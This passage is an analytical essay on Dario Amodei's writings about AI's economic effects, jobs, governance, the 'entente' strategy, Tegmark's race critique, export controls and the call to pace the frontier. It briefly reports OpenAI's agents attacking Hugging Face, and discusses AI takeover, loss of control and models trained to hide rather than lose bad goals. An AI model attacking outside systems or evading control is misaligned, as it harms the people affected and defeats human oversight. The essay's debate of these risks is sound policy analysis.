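| Economic growth | Population growth | Income per person after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | $3,200 | $5,200 |
| 10% | 2.5% | $2,800 | $4,100 |
| 20% | 0% | $5,000 | $12,400 |
| 20% | 2.5% | $4,400 | $9,700 |

China's income per person is about $13,000. Even in the dream scenario, sub-Saharan Africa only approaches that level at the end of the period, and with population growth it needs about 12 years to reach it. The scenario falls further short of the claim about the rest of the developing world. To pass $75,000 in ten years, a country has to start at about $12,000, nearly China's level. India, at about $2,700, would reach about $17,000.

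Amodei's precedent for rapid growth is East Asia, where several economies grew by about 10 percent a year in the late 20th century. He credits planners who made a few key policy choices, such as promoting exports, and thinks "AI finance ministers and central bankers" might do as well or better. He then adds another 10 percentage points a year for the spread of technology. But East Asian countries grew so fast largely by adopting technology that already existed elsewhere, so he is probably counting some growth twice.

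East Asian countries also grew by selling goods made with cheap labour, and automation could make that impossible for others. Amodei admits this is a problem for countries that haven't industrialised yet, and leaves it to economists and policymakers. In 2025, the blogger candide-guevara asked how inequality between countries could shrink if physical work were all that people had left to sell.

Forecasts of how much AI will raise economic growth vary widely. Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* notes that income per person in the most advanced economies has grown by about 2 percent a year since 1900. RAND compared a simulated world in which safe AI can fully replace workers with one in which it only assists them. The first grew faster by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, which RAND treats as an upper bound. However, Inference Magazine's *How much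 economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* notes that many growth models produce annual growth of 20 percent or more if machines can do every task. Most economists who study AI ignore the possibility that it will improve itself.

So 20 percent growth isn't absurd, but those models reach it by automating everything, which is very different from improving economic policy in poor countries. In January 2026 Amodei recalled suggesting that sustained growth of "10–20%" might be possible, without mentioning that the 20 percent had been a dream scenario for developing countries.

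### Research or ordinary work?

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* criticises Amodei for expecting the gains from AI to come mainly through research. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9 percent a year from 1988 to 2022, and Epoch attributes only about a fifth of that growth to research and development, and about half to giving workers more equipment and other capital. The US also spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so there is much more to gain from automating ordinary jobs.

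Epoch also argues that AI will automate ordinary jobs first. It lists 14 tasks that medical scientists do and judges that only six can be done by abstract reasoning alone. The rest include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. An AI that could do all 14 could already do many other jobs. Matthew Barnett, who wrote the piece with Ege Erdil, had earlier called Amodei's statements about growth "tame", meaning that they probably understated it.

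Epoch's reading of Amodei is a little harsh, since half of his 20 percent comes from technology spreading through the economy. Economic output is also a poor measure of what research is worth to people. A cheap pill that prevented Alzheimer's might add little to GDP but still matter more than a great deal of office automation. Although mathematics doesn't require lab work, the mathematical results of 2026 show that AI can reach the front of at least one research field before replacing most office workers.

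For medicine, Epoch's order still seems more likely than the reverse. If so, many people will lose work to AI before it cures any of their illnesses, and they may be much less willing to accept AI than Amodei's essay suggests.

### Why people would keep their jobs for a while

In 2024 Amodei expected people to stay employed at first, partly because AI would do only some of each job. If AI does 90 percent of the work on a contract, a lawyer can finish ten contracts in the time that one used to take. All the lawyers keep their jobs if clients want ten times as many contracts, but if clients want only four times as many, 60 percent of the lawyers have no work. In general, if AI does a share s of the work, each person's output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s), until s reaches 1 and the job no longer needs a person.

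Even then, people might still find work through comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can draft 100 contracts or inspect 10 houses, while a person can draft one contract or inspect one house. For each house inspected, the AI gives up 10 contracts and the person gives up only one. If ten people spend an hour drafting while the AI inspects, they produce 10 contracts and 10 inspections. If they swap, they produce 100 contracts and 10 inspections. The AI's owner and the people it hires as inspectors therefore both gain at any wage worth between one and ten contracts an hour.

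But this also caps the wage. If AI becomes so cheap that drafting a contract costs one cent, nobody will pay a person more than ten cents an hour to inspect houses, and the cost of hiring and paying that person would easily exceed the saving. Comparative advantage guarantees some gain from trade, but not a wage that people can live on. The argument also depends on AI's time being scarce. An owner who can run another copy for almost nothing has little reason to save the AI for contracts.

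Amodei accepted in 2024 that the argument would fail in the long run, once AI was good and cheap enough, but he thought it might hold "even a little past" the arrival of a "country of geniuses", especially for physical work. Mowshowitz called the argument "pure cope" in the long run and expected it to fail rather fast.

He was vague about what would come afterwards. A large universal basic income might be a small part of the answer. Or AI systems might run a capitalist economy among themselves and give resources to people based on what the AIs thought was worth rewarding. He said all such ideas had "tons of possible problems" and would need a lot of experimentation.

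### His later warnings about jobs

Amodei became much more worried over the next two years. In 2025 he predicted that AI could displace half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He defended this prediction at length in *The Adolescence of Technology*. He accepted that workers had always recovered from new technology. About 90 percent of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and when machines took over farm work, people moved to factories and later to offices. He said he would bet "pretty strongly" against AI following the same pattern.

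One reason is speed. In two years, models went from struggling with a line of code to writing nearly all of some engineers' code. Another is breadth. A junior analyst who loses a job in finance might normally try consulting or law, but AI is learning all three at once and would probably be good at any new jobs that appeared too. A third is that developers quickly fix the gaps in AI's abilities that might otherwise leave work for people.

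His most uncomfortable argument is that AI is advancing from lower to higher levels of ability, so it may displace people of lower intellectual ability whatever their profession. Retraining can't solve that, and he fears that they could become an unemployed or very poorly paid "underclass". Employers would no longer need these people even if they liked AI, whereas the underclass in his 2024 essay consisted of people who refused to use it.

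He also describes how an AI company could earn $3 trillion a year by supplying labour at 20 percent of what people cost and winning a quarter of the market. People now earn about $60 trillion a year worldwide, so the company would be doing work that now pays people $15 trillion.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, Amodei sounded less certain, calling lasting job loss "a decent possibility" that everyone should try to prevent. He proposed wage insurance, which would pay people forced into lower-paid jobs the difference between their old and new salaries. He also wanted tax incentives for employers to avoid layoffs. If demand for labour fell permanently, he wrote, governments might need to fund a basic income by taxing AI companies or capital gains. Anthropic published a policy framework for job displacement alongside the essay and promised substantial money to support it.

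Amodei's five-year limit runs to 2030, so it is too early to call the forecast wrong, but employment data gave it little support when he defended it. In January he agreed with critics that AI was probably not displacing jobs yet. By June he could point to teams of a few people building businesses with revenues of hundreds of millions of dollars. This shows that some companies need very few workers, but not that anyone has lost a job. Anthropic's Economic Index tracks which tasks people use Claude for, so it can show AI taking over a task but not what happened to the person who used to do it. In June Amodei was still asking governments to collect better data on what happens to these workers.

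### Meaning without work

Amodei thought in 2024 that finding meaning in an economy run largely by AI would be easier than organising one. He pointed out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything, and it doesn't seem to bother them much. He enjoys video games and cycling up mountains even though others are far better at both. He thought that meaning came mostly from relationships, and that people could still spend years on difficult projects that nobody would pay for.

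Mowshowitz agreed that chess players have coped well with machines that beat them, but he suspected that activities would feel empty without some "ultimate reason" behind them. The blogger candide-guevara worried more about people in mid-life who grew up believing that hard work would earn them respect. The blogger spent several hours on a critique of Amodei's essay, then asked Claude for a rebuttal and got an elaborate one in seconds.

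The newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge raised a problem that Amodei's examples don't address. Even if everything else goes well, people might go "from active participants to passive spectators" while AI makes all the progress. Someone can be happy as a mediocre cyclist, but they still belong to a species that runs its own affairs, and losing that is very different from losing a race. Amodei came closer to this worry in January 2026, when he imagined AIs telling people what to do at every moment, so that they live good lives but have no freedom or pride in what they have done.

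### Who decides

The question of who would be in charge became a public dispute in November 2026. Axios (2026), in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported that some Anthropic employees think humanity should hand some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and that he had constantly called in his essays for legitimate democratic processes to govern AI.

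Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, answers that a democratic process would start by asking whether to build the technology. He doubts that any public would vote for machines designed to replace its labour. Anthropic consulted about 1,000 Americans on the principles that guide Claude, but Lovely objects that AI companies only ask people how they would adjust the technology, then decide for themselves what to do with the answers. He also notes that in September Amodei told CBS he favoured some kind of joint oversight by democratic governments, which would be "the work of years", though Amodei thinks powerful AI could arrive much sooner.

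The timing problem is real, but Lovely's claim that Amodei would never accept a fully subordinate position to governments is weaker, because in June Amodei proposed letting the US government block the release of dangerous models. That power would apply to models that companies had already built, however, so it doesn't answer Lovely's main objection. Lovely offers no evidence of how people would vote, and elected governments could already have banned this work, though not banning it is a weak form of consent.

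Amodei's denial fits his 2024 statement that governments shouldn't turn economic policy over to AI. It fits less well with his idea of AI finance ministers, or of AI systems deciding what to reward people for. In Newsweek's *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026), he distinguished between AI governing society and AI completing a task, such as driving a car. Deciding how much each person gets to live on is surely governing. His only safeguard in 2024 was that the AIs' judgment would ultimately derive from human values, which leaves open who could overrule them. In January 2026 he warned that democracy may stop working if the economy no longer needs ordinary people, because they would lose their leverage. If he is right, voters should settle how to share the wealth before they lose their jobs.

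## The entente strategy: a lead for democracies

Amodei expects AI to improve health and reduce poverty almost by its nature, but he sees no reason to expect it to favour democracy or peace. Human conflicts have two sides, and AI can help either. If anything, he thinks it suits autocrats, because it makes propaganda and surveillance more effective. American policymakers once expected trade to liberalise China, and many people expected the internet to spread democracy. Neither hope came true, so he wants democracies to be ahead when powerful AI arrives.

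Under Amodei's "entente strategy", a coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips and scale up its AI quickly, while denying its rivals chips and the machines that make them. It would use the resulting lead, even a temporary one, to gain military superiority. It would also offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its efforts to promote democracy. As more countries joined, the coalition's worst adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the contest and taking the same deal.

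Amodei compares the offer to Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower launched in 1953 to share nuclear technology with countries that promised to use it peacefully. The comparison is less reassuring than he probably intended. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. A coalition that provided AI over the internet could at least cut off a country that misused it, but every member's hospitals would then depend on the coalition's goodwill.

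Amodei hopes the strategy could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won for good.

Amodei took the name "entente" from a paper he described as forthcoming from RAND, the American policy research organisation. RAND does not seem to have published it under that name. Its later work is more cautious. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) sets out six possible strategies and some first steps that the country would not regret. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster on the way to advanced AI, and describes this as explicitly not a strategy for winning the race.

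### Dissidents, courts and public services

Amodei thinks AI might favour freedom inside every country once democracies control the best AI. Democracies could then provide news and AI services that censors can't block. He mentions Srđa Popović, who helped topple Slobodan Milošević in Serbia and has written about how to break a dictator's psychological hold on people. Amodei imagines giving everyone access to a superhuman AI version of Popović.

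This fits badly with the bargain Amodei wants to offer. A dictator who agreed to stop competing would also let in an AI that helps his citizens remove him, so most dictators would presumably rather keep competing.

At home, he hopes AI could make courts fairer. Laws rely on vague phrases such as "cruel and unusual punishment", and the people who interpret them are often biased. AI is the first technology that can make such judgements repeatably. It could assist judges, though he doesn't want it to replace them, and researchers could check a model for hidden bias more thoroughly than anyone can check a judge. But repeatability could also spread bias beyond one judge's courtroom, because a biased model could make the same mistake in every court, including the one that hears the appeal.

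Amodei's most practical idea is an AI that helps people get every public service they are legally entitled to and comply with confusing government rules. He thinks bad experiences with agencies such as tax offices cause much of the public's cynicism about government. He is much less confident about these ideas than about medicine, and says they may be "unrealistically utopian".

### Tegmark's suicide race

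Max Tegmark, who runs an AI safety research group at MIT, attacked the strategy in *The Hopium Wars* (2024), published the same month as the essay. He reads "scaling quickly" as racing to build AGI, and argues that China would respond by racing too and both sides would cut corners on safety. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this a "suicide race" because both sides lose if either one finishes.

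That is true only if the winner can't control what it has built. Tegmark thinks AGI will probably arrive before anyone knows how to control it. He says most alignment work trains models not to say bad things, rather than not to want bad things, and compares this to teaching a committed Nazi to hide his views. He challenges companies to publish a real plan. He sees no honest reason to keep one secret, since a company that loses the race is still better off if the winner's AGI is under control.

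His alternative is "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve specific goals. Governments would set safety standards for it, as they do for drugs and aircraft, with numerical limits. Jet engines, for example, fail less than once in a million hours. AGI would have to wait until its developers could offer a comparable guarantee, even if that took decades. He thinks this could start without a treaty, because neither the US government nor the Chinese Communist Party gains by letting its own companies build something that would remove it from power. Later, both could push the rest of the world to adopt the same standards.

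Several people who replied to Tegmark on LessWrong liked his criticism of the entente better than his alternative. One asked whether tool AI was any safer than other AI. Tegmark answered that he had defined it as controllable, and that companies would have to demonstrate this before release. But someone pointed out that, on that definition, his advice is simply to build AI safely. Requiring proof before release is a real policy, though few of the AI agents now in use would pass. Another commenter expected enforcement to get harder every year because, as computing becomes cheaper, inspectors would have to watch small data centres, then home servers, and eventually personal computers.

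The commenter Akash asked what the United States should do if China clearly refused to cooperate. Tegmark replied that each country would hold back out of self-interest, but he didn't say what to do if one of them went ahead. Others noted that a government could regulate consumer products while building AGI in secret for its military, and that some leaders would rather risk losing control of AI than let a rival win.

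One commenter argued that racing can be rational even if it will probably end in an AI takeover. For illustration, count losing control as a cost of 1 and a rival's victory as a cost of 0.5, and suppose that a country that joins the race has an 80 percent chance of beating its rival if nobody loses control. Let p be the chance that a race ends in loss of control, and q the chance that the rival goes ahead even if this country holds back. The expected costs are:

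- racing: p + (1 − p) × 0.2 × 0.5
- holding back: q × [p + (1 − p) × 0.5]

If p is 10 percent, racing is the better choice when q is above about 35 percent. If p is 50 percent, q has to be above 73 percent, and if p is 90 percent, above 96 percent. So a country that is sure its rival will go ahead should race almost regardless of the danger.

But the formulas leave out any danger that a second racer adds. Suppose the chance of losing control is 10 percent if the rival builds AGI alone and 50 percent if both countries race. Racing and not racing then have the same expected loss, 0.55, even if the rival is certain to go ahead, so racing gains nothing. Tegmark's claim that competition makes both sides careless therefore matters more to his case than his claim that AGI is uncontrollable.

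### From DeepSeek to "2028"

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower reported cost, and many people concluded that export controls had failed. In a post called *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that the controls mattered more than ever. He wrote that if China couldn't get millions of chips, only the United States and its allies would have the most powerful models, at least for a while. They could then use AI to help build better AI, which could turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. In an interview with ChinaTalk, he said that one Chinese company had joined the three to five American ones near the frontier, and that whether it stayed there depended on how many chips it could get. That December, Anthropic's Chhabra (2025) told the US Senate that chips and the tools to make them were the most important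 factor the country could control.

According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, Amodei's central demand in "The Adolescence of Technology" in January 2026 was that democracies should not use AI in ways that make them more like their autocratic adversaries. In the 2024 essay, he had worried about autocrats using AI for surveillance and propaganda but had set no such limit on democracies.

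The most detailed version of the strategy is Anthropic's *2028*, published in May 2026. Anthropic puts the American lead at several months at least and wants to extend it to 12 to 24 months. It cites an estimate that the Chinese company Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Anthropic credits Chinese laboratories with talent but says they have stayed close by getting around the rules. It says they smuggle chips, and US prosecutors have charged three people with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China. They also rent computers in South-East Asia, which is legal because American law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In a practice known as distillation, they use thousands of fake accounts to collect answers from American models and train their own models on those answers.

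Anthropic argues that a big lead would make AI safer, because companies and governments in a close race feel pressure to skip precautions. It also expects China to take talks on safety more seriously if America is well ahead. Tegmark fears the same pressure but thinks trying to win creates it. A national lead would relieve only part of that pressure, because American companies also race one another.

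This version also changes the coalition. Amodei originally proposed sharing the benefits with an ever wider group of countries. In Anthropic's good scenario, every frontier company is American, and the rest of the world runs on American AI that it has bought. Selling them AI might still help these countries, but it gives other democracies little say in how the leader uses its advantage.

By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei counted export controls among the earlier measures that were not enough.

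### What a lead would buy

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances matter too. If AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

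China may be running a different race from the one Amodei describes. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, China accepts being a year or two behind in models and hopes to win by putting AI into robots, drones and missile systems sooner. Anthropic partly concedes the point in *2028*, saying that faster adoption could make up for weaker models.

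Amodei's best answer is that a lead could grow if AI builds AI. But in footnote 10 of the 2024 essay, he expected this effect to be smaller than people imagine. If he was right, followers should catch up. If AI does improve itself rapidly, the lead is worth much more, but Tegmark's warning about losing control is also much more serious. Either way, part of Amodei's case for the entente gets weaker.

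A bid for superiority can also give the rival a reason to race. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) describes a widely read post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher. Liu expects AI to match his own work within a year and calls the competition a "cruel arms race", but he keeps working on AI, partly because he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. This is one researcher's opinion and weak evidence of what Xi Jinping will do. Still, Liu builds the models, and his reaction is the one Tegmark predicted.

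*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, questions whether China is a threat to other countries. Amodei fears a Chinese lead partly because China is an autocracy with a high-tech surveillance state, yet he concedes that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from it. Repression at home is poor evidence of a plan to dominate others, and a commenter under Tegmark's post thought people far from both countries were more likely to experience American bombs than Chinese ones. Anthropic gives better evidence of a threat abroad, pointing to Chinese hacking of foreign governments and companies and to exports of surveillance technology that help other autocrats stifle dissent. These activities do real harm in other countries, though they fall well short of conquest.

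The race story is also convenient for AI companies. Tegmark noted that the tobacco and oil industries have come up with creative arguments against regulation too, and The Decoder reported that critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition. Export controls do hold back Anthropic's Chinese rivals. But Chhabra told the Senate that in September 2025 the company had stopped serving businesses anywhere in the world that were majority-owned by owners based in China or other restricted countries. That must have cost it sales, although it also makes its models harder to copy.

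### Pacing the frontier

In *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, Puel (2026) recalls that in January 2026 Amodei still thought it was basically impossible to slow AI down, because autocracies would carry on if democracies stopped. Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. Four days earlier, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. In *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*, Mok (2026) dates the start of the week's uproar to that resignation.

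In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says he also changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He also warned against treating the attack as one company's failure, because milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

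He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when researchers first proposed one, because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about the dangers. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do show what can go wrong, so he thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. Companies would go on training models, but would take enough time to make them safe and let outsiders check. He proposes three steps:

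1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. They check that it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because it is legally difficult for competitors to coordinate.
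3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei has kept much of the entente strategy, and still wants democracies to coordinate first and the United States to keep its lead. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or chip-making equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. But he has dropped "scaling quickly", the part Tegmark objected to most. The third step also allows negotiation with rivals before they accept the coalition's terms.

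The ban on chips now has a second purpose, because a lead would let American companies slow down without falling behind. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and its companies take a year longer to reach the next level of capability. China would get there six months before them, unless it slowed down by at least six months too. A lead of 12 to 24 months would be enough for most of the delay Amodei wants, but the United States didn't have a lead that long when Anthropic published its estimate in May.

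Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Donald Trump, who was posting that week about winning the race. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues instead that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on. Anthropic's own account of distillation supports this. It is much less certain how much of China's progress comes from copying. If little of it does, slowing American companies could help China a lot.

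Stan reported that the Chinese government dismissed the plan as a Cold War script. In the United States, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) also accused Amodei of agitating for an AI Cold War. The third step needs Beijing's trust, and asking for an agreement and a tighter blockade in the same essay was a poor way to get it. Amodei could reply that China has no reason to negotiate unless it is behind, but he has little evidence for that yet.

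Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself. Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. In a companion post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Amodei had compared his embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them, whereas METR has no power to fine anyone.

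Karpf is right about enforcement, though Amodei had already asked governments to require the first step of other leading companies. In November, in the second part of the essay, he proposed principles for legislation and listed what Anthropic was doing voluntarily to follow them. He also rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on the choices of its builders and the societies that govern it. This also supports Karpf's position, since it means someone has to be able to overrule a company that chooses badly.

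### The dispute with the Pentagon

In 2024 Amodei wrote that the entente would require close cooperation between AI companies and democratic governments. Anthropic tried this and had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, as The Decoder notes. The company then asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger national security.

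The courts have disagreed about these designations. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

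The government has a reasonable point about who should decide, since voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic, and a military can't easily rely on a supplier that might change the product during a war. But Anthropic was asking the government to do roughly what Amodei had said democracies must do to stay different from autocracies. His strategy assumes that a democratic government with the best AI will use it democratically, and the first big test of cooperation ended in court over whether a company could insist that the government do so.
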